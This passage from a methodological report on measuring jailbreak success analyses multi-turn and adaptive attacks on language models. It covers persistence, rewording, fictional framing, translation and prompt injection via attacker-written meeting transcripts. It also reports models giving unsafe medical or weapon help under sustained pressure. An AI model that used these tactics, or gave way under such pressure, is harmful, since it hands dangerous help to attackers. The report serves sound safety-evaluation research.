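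A tester can't easily make 1,000 attempts at every goal, so Feng and colleagues also tried to predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts. The obvious method, which estimates each goal's p from its own attempts and puts the estimates into the formula for ASR@k, missed the measured rate by 12 percentage points on average. This is because it gives a goal with no successes in 100 attempts an estimated p of zero, when the true value could be 0.5%, which would almost guarantee a success within 1,000. Their own method estimates the spread of p from all the goals together and missed by 1.7 points.

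The Beta curve passed the researchers' test of fit in nine of twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. But it implies that repeated attempts eventually succeed on every goal, which may be false if, for example, a filter always blocks some requests. Feng and colleagues allow for this by giving a share π of the goals a p of exactly zero. ASR@k then levels off at 1 − π, as it does for Model B, where π = 0.95. Testers cannot distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a million with any practical number of attempts.

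### Hazard and survival

Everything so far assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the next. In a conversation it does, so there is no single p to raise to the power of k.

Statisticians who study the time until an event, such as a death or a machine breakdown, use two quantities that don't require independence. Let T be the turn at which a conversation first produces a harmful reply. The *hazard* at turn t, written h(t), is the chance that the first harmful reply comes at turn t, given that none came before it. The *survival curve*, S(t), is the share of conversations with no harmful reply up to and including turn t. To survive t turns, a conversation has to survive each of them, so

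S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The ASR under the any-turn rule is 1 − S(t). If the hazard is the same at every turn, p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^t.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied these tools to language models in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. They challenged nine models up to eight times after a correct answer and recorded the round in which each model first gave a wrong one. The same method can be used for harmful replies. It also handles conversations that end before the model fails. If a model is still correct after eight challenges, the tester knows only that T is greater than eight, and statisticians call such a case *censored*. Leaving censored conversations out of an average would make failures seem to come sooner than they do.

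A falling hazard looks like a model growing more careful, but it can come from uneven weakness alone. Model B's hazard is 5% on the first attempt and zero from then on, although B itself never changes. All its weak goals fail at once, and only strong ones are left. Under the Beta model, the hazard at attempt t is

h(t) = α / (α + β + t − 1)

which always falls as t grows. For the random-changes attack above, GPT-4.1-mini's hazard drops from 14.7% on the first attempt to 3.2% on the tenth, while Llama-3.1-8B's goes from 5.4% to 3.4%. So Llama-3.1-8B has the higher hazard from the tenth attempt, but its total takes another 40 or so to catch up.

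If attempts are independent, the hazard pooled over goals can stay level or fall, but it can't rise. A rising hazard is therefore a sign that something changes between attempts, such as the attacker's skill or how readily the model complies.

### Two models tied at the first turn

Sheoran and Hao (2026) report the clearest case of two models responding differently to the same persistent attacker in *MultiTurnPSB*. They began with 466 patient questions that invite unsafe medical answers, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the attacker, then read the conversation and wrote three more messages, choosing its own tactics. GPT-4o-mini also scored each reply on a five-point scale, where 3 or more counted as unsafe.

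| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The difference at turn 1 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). By turn 4, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 19 times Claude's. Almost all of GPT-4.1-mini's increase came at turn 2, when about half of the attacker's messages did little more than restate the request. Claude became firmer over the conversation, explicitly naming the attacker's manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies.

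Each percentage is the share of all 466 conversations with an unsafe reply at that turn. Every conversation ran for four turns, even if an earlier reply had been unsafe, so these figures are not hazards, which would count only conversations with no earlier unsafe reply. They also don't give the any-turn rate, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, but they do set limits on it. Claude's any-turn rate must be at least 31.8%, its rate at turn 1, and at most 74.7%, the sum of its four rates, which it would reach only if no conversation contained two unsafe replies. GPT-4.1-mini's is at least 78.8%. Claude is therefore safer by either measure, but the ratio between the models' any-turn rates is between 1.05 and 3.1, far below 19.

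Claude's improvement may also be partly due to a weak attacker. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to attack itself, 49.4% of the target's second replies were unsafe, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini was the attacker. Later turns of that experiment are unusable because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to write attacks, and its refusals were sent to the target as if they were user messages. By turn 4, this happened in 54% of conversations. No matching run used Claude to attack GPT-4.1-mini, so we don't know how large the gap between Claude and GPT-4.1-mini would be under a stronger attacker.

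The attacker's freedom also mattered for GPT-4.1-mini. Sheoran and Hao also used scripted follow-ups and got an unsafe rate of 58.6% at turn 4. The rate barely changed (59.7%) when an AI attacker could reword those follow-ups after reading the replies but had to keep the same sequence of tactics. It rose to 78.8% when the attacker could choose its tactics. A scripted test may therefore miss part of the effect of persistence, even when its messages suit the topic.

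Persistence also changed how subjects compared in safety. At turn 1, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies to 15% of the questions inviting health misinformation and 70% of those inviting a misdiagnosis. At turn 4, the rates were 84% and 85%. A developer who ran only a one-turn test could have concluded that misdiagnosis was the urgent problem and that misinformation was mostly under control.

### Attacker learning without conversation memory

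In an adaptive conversation, the attacker learns from the model's replies, and the conversation also becomes part of the model's input. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) separated these two effects by giving the attacker a record of all earlier rounds and starting the defending model afresh in each one. In this report's terms, each round was a fresh attempt, though the attacker could learn from the earlier ones.

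The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a routine job on material that the attacker partly controls. In one of them, the model lists the action items in a meeting transcript, and the attacker has written part of the transcript. Three models played both attacker and defender. Success was 0–1% in the first round and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds, depending on the defender. A revised version of *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives slightly lower totals, 7.9–16.8%, and shows how they built up:

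| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 change places between the tenth and fifteenth rounds, but with 315 runs per defender, the difference between them is well within chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the weakest throughout. Over all 945 runs, the hazard was about 0.3% in round 1, averaged 1.7% per round in rounds 2 and 3, and then settled at 0.5–0.8%. Independent attempts can't produce that rise, and the defender had no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker must have been getting better.

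A smaller experiment supports this directly. The researchers gave attackers 15 attempts and let only some of them see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this access succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while those without it succeeded in none. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The attackers with access also saw feedback from the scoring program, which a real attacker might not have. Even so, extra attempts helped little here when attackers couldn't see the earlier ones.

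What the attacker learned was mostly specific to the model it had attacked. When the researchers replayed successful sequences of messages, they worked in 67% of trials on the original target and 12% of trials on the other two models. There were exceptions, such as sequences developed against GPT-5.4, which worked about as well on Gemini. But a fixed set of messages collected from attacks on one model will often understate how vulnerable another model is to an attacker who adapts to it.

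The study also compared fresh defenders with defenders that could see the earlier rounds, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in three scenarios. Memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%, but almost all of the reduction came from the meeting transcripts, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, they fell only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36, so seeing a pattern of attempts may not make a model safer in general.

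The attacker's instructions mattered even more. In those runs, the instructions described a defender that starts afresh each round. When they described a continuing conversation instead, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against fresh defenders and 14.8% of the time against those with memory, so memory now seemed to weaken resistance. In each pair, one group of attackers had the wrong description of its opponent, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Memory can apparently help or harm a model's resistance, depending on the task and on how the attacker uses the conversation.

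### Successes that came early

Successful attacks in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) came almost at once. If persistence mattered mainly by wearing models down, successes should have built up over a conversation. The study used an open model, fine-tuned to write attacks, against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model faced five goals, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. The same three models served as judges, and an attack counted as successful only if at least two of them rated the reply detailed and mostly usable.

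Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, at an average round of 1.25. That average leaves out the 11 conversations that never succeeded, so a hazard table gives a fuller picture:

| Round | Conversations with no success so far | First successes | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 73% |
| 3–10 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 73% |

The one successful attack in round 2 had much the same goal as the bank message in the earlier example. A one-turn test would have recorded a refusal, because GPT-5.2 refused to write the message when asked directly. It then complied after the attacker gave a different reason for wanting the message.

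In the conversations where the attack never succeeded, the models' replies settled into refusals by rounds 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have detected the attacker's intent and become more resistant. This is possible and would fit Claude Sonnet's behaviour in *MultiTurnPSB*. But the hazard would also fall if the models gave way first on the goals they resisted least, and the attacker may have run out of new approaches. It was trained on single requests, and in earlier trial runs of up to 30 turns it gradually dropped its goal and began to thank the other model for its insights. It also refused to attack three times, always against Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks.

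Fifteen conversations are too few to rule out later failures. If one in five of the conversations that survived round 2 would normally fail by round 10, a sample of 11 such conversations would still show no failures about 9% of the time. The study is better evidence that a good opening message can make persistence unnecessary than that persistence doesn't work.

### Fifty replies later

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed conversations for much longer and found a steady decline in safety. They tested three open-weight models on one request for specialised medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every message.

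For the first six replies, the researchers had each side produce two alternatives at every step and followed every branch, repeating the process ten times. The number of branches doubles with each message, which makes this impossible in longer conversations, so they sampled 2,500 single-path conversations for each model and request to reach the 51st reply. The table gives the share of safe replies.

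| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On the medical request, Llama-3.2-3B starts ahead of GPT-OSS-20B and ends behind it. On the weapon request, all three models start level and then separate. These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the models, because each model faced a copy of itself, so a more capable model met a more capable attacker. Salmani and Lewis examine whether safety lasts and do not rank the models.

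Most usefully, the study measured the user's messages separately from the model's replies. This helps show whether replies became less safe simply because the simulated user made increasingly harmful requests. The classifier marked more of the user's messages as safe as the conversation went on, and after about the 15th to 20th exchange the share was near or above 50% for much of the time. Over the same stretch, the model's replies continued to become less safe. Salmani and Lewis infer that a reply depends on the accumulated conversation as well as the latest message. Once a model has given partial help, its earlier replies may make further help more likely.

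They are careful not to treat this as proof, with good reason. The label measures how harmful a message appears rather than how well it works, and a message such as "can you expand on the second step?" looks harmless to a classifier but may be just what the attacker needs. An adversarial history can also influence how the classifier scores the latest reply. Finally, the conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, whereas those in *ADVERSA* stopped at the first success. Some of the unsafe replies in the later rows of a long conversation therefore follow up on help the model had already given, so the decline can't be read as a rising hazard.

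With only two goals and three fairly small models, it is also unclear how common such a decline is. To check whether the conversation history is responsible, a tester could take the user's late messages, fill in whatever they refer to, and send them to the same model in a new conversation. If the model refused there after complying in the original, the earlier conversation would be the likely cause. If it complied in both, the messages alone would be enough to explain the result.

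## Collecting data in which the two tests can be compared

Most of the comparisons described so far changed several things at once. A new study can avoid this by testing the same models on the same goals in every format and changing one thing at a time.

### Four conditions, one set of goals

The table is based on a limit of five messages per goal. Another limit would work as well, provided it is the same for every model and all three kinds of sustained pressure.

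| Condition | What the attacker sends | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | The opening request, once | |
| Fresh attempts | Five messages, each in a new conversation | More tries |
| Scripted conversation | The same five messages, in order, in one conversation | The model's memory of earlier turns |
| Adaptive conversation | The same opening request, then up to four messages chosen after reading each reply | The attacker's freedom to respond |

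Each scripted message has to make sense on its own, so that the fresh attempts and the scripted conversation differ only in memory. A message such as "Expand on the second step" would make no sense in a new conversation. The scripts in *TAF-MED* come close to meeting this requirement, because the user restates one aim in different terms. Real attackers do refer back to earlier replies, and the adaptive condition allows this.

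The fresh attempts also mix the effect of trying again with the effect of changing the wording. Sending the opening request five times unchanged would separate the two. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this kind of repetition as the baseline that any new attack should beat.

A separate one-attempt run costs more than taking the one-turn score from the first turn of each conversation, but it prevents the two rankings from agreeing partly because they share data, as they did in *TAF-MED*. It also provides a check. All four conditions open with the same request, so the share of unsafe first replies should differ only by chance. If it differs by more than that, something else has changed, such as a setting or the model version.

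Researchers need to check the goals before sending them to any model. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities that a published jailbreak study had treated as harmful. They found one clear violation of the provider's policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that plainly broke no rule. A test that includes permitted requests can count helpful answers as unsafe.

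### Equal budgets and a stopping rule

Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on the open-weight model Vicuna, one that places the request in a fictional scene and one that keeps rewording it, using the same 50 goals and the same judge. At first, the fictional attack got one reply per goal and succeeded on 32% of goals, while the rewording attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. The researchers then allowed both attacks five replies per goal. The fictional attack's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. They can't say how much of this came from the number of replies, because the rewording attack also lost four of its five starting points.

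In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure the budget in target calls, which are replies generated by the model under attack. Every attack uses them, and a tester can count them even for a closed model. The researchers recorded the success rates of 11 attacks at the same budgets. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack in which a second model searches for better wordings had a 60.5% success rate after five calls, compared with 43.5% for random surface changes to the text. After 100 calls, the random changes were ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%. A study comparing models can likewise plot each model's results from one attempt up to the limit, so that readers can see any change in the ranking.

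Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can still differ in other ways. An attacking model may draft and discard many messages before it sends one, so He and colleagues count its calls separately.

They also stop an attack at its first success. That saves money and is enough to calculate an any-turn rate, but not a final-turn rate, and it doesn't show whether a model recovers after a lapse. A false alarm by the judge can also end an attack that might have really succeeded later. Fresh attempts and scripted conversations should therefore run to the end. Adaptive conversations can too, if the attacker is instructed to keep pursuing the goal after a success.

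The tester should store one row per reply, with the goal, model version, settings, condition, attacker, attempt, turn, full text and verdict. Anyone can calculate ASR@k, a hazard or a final-turn rate from these rows, but nobody can recover the rows from a total. For example, two models that each fail on 20 of 100 goals might fail on the same 20 or have none in common. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the logged data from earlier work lacked the detail they needed for their reanalysis.

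### No common question after the first reply

An exam can rank pupils because they all answer the same questions. Item response theory also depends on this, since it estimates an item's difficulty from how many models fail it. In an adaptive conversation, the opening request is the only message that every model receives. Suppose model A gives in to the attacker's third message, while model B withstands its third. B may be more resistant, or the attacker may have sent it a weaker message. When each message goes to only one model, the data can't show which explanation is right.

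Scripts solve most of the problem if the fixed messages still fit each model's replies. To check this, *DistressBench* tried 18 of its scripts on four models before the main test and went ahead only if at least 90% of the transitions were plausible. A scripted attacker can't adapt, though, and this can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini in *MultiTurnPSB*.

Reusing whole transcripts would give every model the same text to answer, but each model would be continuing from replies it might never have written. *DistressBench* has an annex of 20 adversarial conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which one Gemini model wrote every reply. *DistressBench* doesn't use the annex to rank models, and says that each model would first have to generate its own side of the conversations.

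Another remedy is to define the item as a goal plus an attack procedure, which specifies the attacker, its instructions and a limit of five turns. Every model then faces the same item even though the attacker's wording varies, as in an oral exam where one examiner asks each candidate different follow-up questions. Because one conversation is only one sample of what the procedure might produce, the tester has to repeat it. The result also applies only to that attacker, so updating the attacking model creates a new item.

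Which model looks safest can depend on the attack. He and colleagues tested five models, each with a budget of 100 calls per goal. Random surface changes to the request succeeded on 54.5% of goals against GPT-4o, the lowest rate of the five, and on 71.0% and 92.0% against OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. When a second model revised the request after each refusal, the rates were 78.5% for GPT-4o and only 30.5% and 41.0% for the gpt-oss models. A study that used only one of these attacks would not have shown that the other reverses the order of GPT-4o and the gpt-oss models.

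The remedy is to use several attackers and treat them as a random sample of possible attackers. In the notation of the item response curve, with a set to 1 for simplicity, the chance that model m gives a safe reply on goal g against attacker r becomes

P(safe) = σ(θ_m − b_g − u_r − w_mr)

Here u_r is the attacker's general strength, and w_mr is how much better it does against this model than its general strength would suggest. The ranking hardly depends on the attacker if the w terms are small, but if they are large, a single attacker can't settle the ranking, however many conversations it holds. With R attackers, the w terms add var(w)/R to the variance of a model's average, and only more attackers can reduce that contribution.

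*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) uses this kind of statistical model for coding agents. It treats the language model, the software built around it and each pairing of the two as random effects, and estimates how much of the variation in results comes from each.

The weak point of this remedy is its assumption that the attackers are a random sample. Testers use the attackers they can get, which are mostly language models with similar training, and three or four of them give only a rough estimate of how much attackers vary. Skilled people may attack in ways that none of these models would.

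### Attackers that refuse and models that return nothing

Many of the models that could serve as attackers have had safety training and sometimes refuse, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in *MultiTurnPSB*. Partly to avoid the safety filters of commercial models, He and colleagues used small open-weight attackers, and they repeated the evaluation with a second attacker of about the same size. Small attackers are probably weaker, so this choice may make every target look safer.

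If the attacker refuses, the tester should catch the refusal before it reaches the target and try again, up to a fixed number of times. Any refusals that remain should count as a separate outcome. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 20 conversations out of 100 and refuses in 10. Counting the refusals as failures gives an ASR of 20%, and leaving them out gives 22%. If the attacker had gone ahead in those ten conversations and succeeded in all of them, the ASR would have been 30%. Reporting the range from 20% to 30% is safer than choosing one figure, especially if the attacker refuses more often against some models than others, as happened in *ADVERSA*.

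Targets can also fail to answer. *DistressBench* gives an empty reply a score of zero because silence does not help a person in crisis. Under that rule, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 (0.716 to 0.694). On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored higher (0.749 to 0.726). The newer version ranked higher overall because a filter blocked fewer of its replies. In a refusal test, the same blanks would normally count as safe replies and help the version with more of them. A company buying the whole service may want the score to reflect the filter, while a researcher studying the model itself may not.

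### Judge error that differs between models

Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of replies that are really harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies it marks harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies it marks harmful. For a test with one reply per goal, the expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The first term counts the harmful replies that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally safe models, the expected scores of 0.46 and 0.60 imply these error rates:

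| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Reporting the judge's accuracy, even separately for each model, would not have revealed the problem. A tester who knows both error rates can undo the bias by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

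This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both models. The rates must come from human-labelled replies, with a separate sample for each model. The correction magnifies any error in the ASR because it divides by a number smaller than 1.

A judge's false alarms distort results more under sustained pressure. Suppose two models never give a harmful reply, but the judge's FPR is 2% for one and 5% for the other. Their ASRs on a one-turn test would be 2% and 5%, a gap that few readers would notice. If an attack counts as a success when the judge flags any of five replies, and the judge's errors are independent, the ASRs become 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10% and 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%. The second model would seem to give way under pressure, although neither did. A tester would need about 600 hand-labelled safe replies from each model to detect this difference in FPR reliably.

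Judges treat some models differently from others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Judges also treat types of attack differently. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translating the request into a less widely used language had the highest success rate of eight attacks (96.0%) when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. It had the lowest (2.7%) under an AI judge that also considered how specific and convincing the answer was. In one sample of 50 replies, 31 had only translated the request back into English. Vicuna was still the most vulnerable of the three target models under every judge.

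A judge's strictness has little effect on a ranking if it applies equally to every model. *DistressBench* rescored 25 models with three different judges, whose scores were 0.045 lower on average. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the original, and no model moved more than two places.

### One reply or the whole conversation

Judges who see only the latest reply will miss harmful content that a model provides in pieces, and may not understand references to earlier replies. If they instead see the whole conversation and give one verdict, that verdict can't show when the model failed, and they may mark a late refusal as a failure because of what came before it. *DistressBench* shows its judges the whole conversation but asks only about the final reply. For attacks, a tester could ask about each reply in turn, showing the conversation up to that point, and then ask whether the whole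 conversation gave the attacker what they wanted.

*DistressBench* also compares two rules for which turns count, using 41 multi-turn conversations that clinicians had labelled. Agreement is measured with κ, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Scoring the final reply gave a κ of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority verdict. Giving credit for a good response at any turn gave 0.61 and changed 13.5% of the verdicts, nearly all in the model's favour. The clinicians had been told to grade the final reply, so this doesn't show that the final-turn rule is better. *DistressBench* acknowledges this and defends the rule on other grounds, mainly that the final reply is the one the user is left with.

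That argument works for support but not for harmful instructions, because the user has already read them by the time the model refuses. Even the *DistressBench* rule, which is otherwise more generous, required every reply to be free of harm. For most attack tests, the any-turn rate is therefore the better main result, with the final-turn rate reported beside it.

The any-turn rule depends on reliable verdicts for individual turns, which can be hard to get. When three clinicians rated 492 individual replies in the *DistressBench* conversations as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, their agreement (κ) was about 0.03. It was 0.64 when they applied specific criteria to the final replies in the same conversations. *DistressBench* withdrew the turn-by-turn ratings and makes no claim about when models fail.

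That figure may be low partly because κ can fall close to zero when nearly all replies get the same label. The clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a reply included a disclaimer, for example, but their κ was only 0.27. The vague question probably lowered agreement too. The *TAF-MED* labels, which concerned unsafe medication advice, were much more consistent. Before using an any-turn rule, a tester should have at least two people label a sample of individual turns, and rewrite the definition of harm if they disagree often.

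### Repeats per goal and the number of models

One reply per goal may be enough to estimate a model's average, but it gives little information about any single goal. With one reply, a model that has a 50% chance of failing on a goal will look either perfectly safe or completely unsafe on it. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) simulated replies in which a single factor determined how safe each model was, then checked how much of the variance that factor appeared to explain. It appeared to explain 24% with one reply per item, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with 30. A researcher with one reply per item could easily have mistaken the single factor for many separate traits.

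Zhang and colleagues settled on ten replies per item as a compromise between accuracy and cost. With 100 goals, 20 models and ten repeats, the single-attempt condition would require 20,000 replies and the other three conditions 100,000 each. The total of 320,000, plus the attacker's own messages, is large but well below the 1.9 million replies that Zhang and colleagues collected.

Repeated runs of the same model don't make up for a shortage of models. The study had 61 test-takers but only 16 different models, most of them run at several temperature settings. Estimated traits differed by only 0.044 on average between two settings of the same model, compared with 0.465 between different models, even when those models' raw success rates were within one percentage point of each other. Using one setting per model gave almost the same ranking (ρ = 0.993), so the extra 45 test-takers added little.

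Human exams usually have far more test-takers than questions, while AI benchmarks usually have far more questions than models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects the estimates in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* According to *Model or Scaffold?*, they found that 30 test-takers were too few to recover the properties of items well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give one reason. If every model above some level passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination never converges. This is more likely when the sample of models is small.

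*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more encouraging about small samples. It estimated item difficulties for capability benchmarks from 12 models, then re-estimated them with each model left out in turn. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. But each new estimate used 11 of the same 12 models, so the test shows that no single model dominates the results, not that the difficulties are correct.

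Jiang and colleagues recommend a more direct check. The tester fits the statistical model to the real data, uses the fitted values to generate artificial replies for the same number of models and items, and fits the statistical model again to those replies. If the second fit doesn't recover the values used to generate the replies, the estimates from the real data can't be trusted either.

With 15 or 20 models, it is also sensible to estimate only the items' difficulties and set every discrimination to 1. Zhang and colleagues found that this simpler version gave almost the same trait estimates (r = 0.977). Models from one family tend to fail together, so 20 models from ten companies provide more information than 20 from two.

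### A checklist for a new study

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and includes a general checklist for benchmark designers. Comparing one-turn tests with sustained pressure requires some more specific steps.

- Write down the estimand for each condition: who attacks, how many replies they get, and what counts as success.
- Have people confirm that each goal is harmful, and use the same goals and opening requests throughout.
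- Choose enough unrelated models, and save their version names, settings and test dates.
- Give all three sustained conditions the same number of target replies, and decide in advance when an attack stops.
- Use at least three attackers in the adaptive condition, save their instructions, and count their refusals for each target.
- Collect about ten repeats per goal and condition, after a small pilot to check the cost.
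- Record empty replies and misunderstood requests separately from refusals.
- Estimate the judge's TPR and FPR for each model in each condition, from replies that people labelled without knowing which model wrote them.
- Choose the main scoring rule before seeing the results, and report the other rule as well.
- Mark in advance any goals that might serve as anchor items.
- Release one row per reply, removing harmful details where necessary.

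For the last step, *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a shared repository for evaluation results, including results on individual items.

### Public item-level data

Some questions can be answered with existing data. The *Measurement Data Bank* from Stanford University's AIMS Lab holds item-level results for 270 benchmarks, 42 of them on safety. The table lists some of its datasets, along with the data released by Zhang and colleagues and by *DistressBench*.

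| Dataset | Models | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, as run by HELM | 81 | One-turn results on 403 items |
| JailbreakBench | 10 | Final replies under five attack methods, with judges' decisions |
| Psychosis-bench | 8 | Ratings of each turn in scripted conversations |
| MHJ | 8 | One-turn and multi-turn versions of 23 goals |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16, in 61 configurations | Ten replies to each of 315 requests in ten languages |
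| *DistressBench* | 25 | Replies and each judge's verdicts for 359 public conversations |

None of these datasets covers all four conditions. The HELM results include many models but only one-turn tests, and Psychosis-bench has turn-level ratings but few models. The closest match is AIMS Lab's *MHJ (Multi-turn Human Jailbreaks)*, which has the same goals in both formats. Its eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and its 23 goals are too few to show much about how any two models compare.

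The requests in MHJ are also encoded, so a model has to decode each request before it can help or refuse. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 2 (full compliance), GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest average, 0.21, and GPT-4o has the highest, 1.08. The older model may have scored low because it failed to understand many of the requests. A second label in the dataset records whether each model understood the question, so a researcher can check this before treating GPT-3.5 Turbo as the safest of the eight models.

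## Checking that a rank difference is more than noise

Suppose a study scores each model on a one-turn test and again under sustained pressure. Some models will change rank between the two, and those changes could be due to chance alone. Conley and Chang's figures for 15 closed models make a good worked example because they include both large reversals and near-ties.

### Two rank correlations by hand

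Spearman's ρ starts from d, the difference between a model's places on the two tests. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If some models tie, each takes the average of the places they share, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of places. Kendall's τ looks at pairs of models instead. If C pairs are in the same order on both tests and D pairs are in opposite orders,

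τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

For nine of the 15 models, Conley and Chang state the one-turn rate in their text or give the change from which it can be calculated. The ranks below compare only those nine models.

| Model | One-turn place | Adaptive place | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 5 | 7 | 4 |
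| Nova 2 Lite | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Nova Lite | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Nova Micro | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 72, so ρ = 1 − 432/720 = 0.40. Of the 36 pairs, 13 change order, so τ = 0.28. Because ρ squares the rank differences, a few big moves dominate it. Nova 2 Lite alone accounts for 25 of the 72.

Without Amazon's three Nova models, ρ rises to 0.89, and only two pairs of adjacent models swap places. Most of the disagreement in this subset therefore comes from one developer's models.

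### Leaving out one developer at a time

That conclusion doesn't hold when the other six models are included. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, which are not among the nine, share eighth and ninth place on the one-turn test and come third and fourth under adaptive attack. With all 15 models, ρ is about 0.48, and removing Amazon's models raises it only to 0.58. The table shows ρ with each developer's models removed in turn, counting the five models in places 2 to 6 of the one-turn ranking as tied, and Mini and Nano as tied with each other.

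| Developer left out | Models remaining | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.48 |
| Amazon | 12 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 0.53 |
| Google | 14 | 0.45 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 0.39 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.34 |

No single developer is responsible for the disagreement. Running the check for every developer also guards against picking out the oddest models, dropping them and reporting the tidier number.

Rates for models from the same developer tend to shift in the same direction. All three Nova models had lower rates under adaptive attack, and all five Claude models had rates about 9 to 13 points higher. The 15 models therefore provide less information than 15 unrelated ones would. Even for unrelated models, a standard approximation gives a ρ of 0.48 a 95% interval of −0.06 to 0.80. That interval applies when the 15 are treated as a sample of models in general. The same calculation for the adolescent-safety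 benchmark's 0.73 gives 0.29 to 0.92. The two intervals overlap so much that the studies can't show whether Cisco's kind of test generally disagrees more with one-turn rankings.

### Near-ties among the safest models

Six of Cisco's models have one-turn rates between 2.2% and 3.6%. Each rate comes from 2,006 prompts, so a rate of 2.74% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. If two models had true rates of 2.6% and 2.7%, independent samples of that size would put them in the wrong order about 42% of the time.

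Ranking gives that difference of a tenth of a point the same weight as the 29 points between Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Nova Lite, which are also neighbours on the one-turn test. For the ten models that remain after removing the Novas, Mini and Nano, ρ could be anything from 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the order of the five models in places 2 to 6 of the one-turn ranking. That range assumes GPT-5.4 stays ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, as their rates suggest. A reader would probably call 0.68 moderate agreement and 0.95 almost perfect agreement.

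With all 15 models, the same reshuffling matters less because other models change rank by much more, and ρ only varies between 0.43 and 0.51. The same caution applies to the seven closely spaced models in Cisco's adaptive column. It is better to publish the rates and their margins of error beside any rank correlation, so that readers can see which swaps may be noise.

### Attacks that share a conversation

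The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p from N independent trials is

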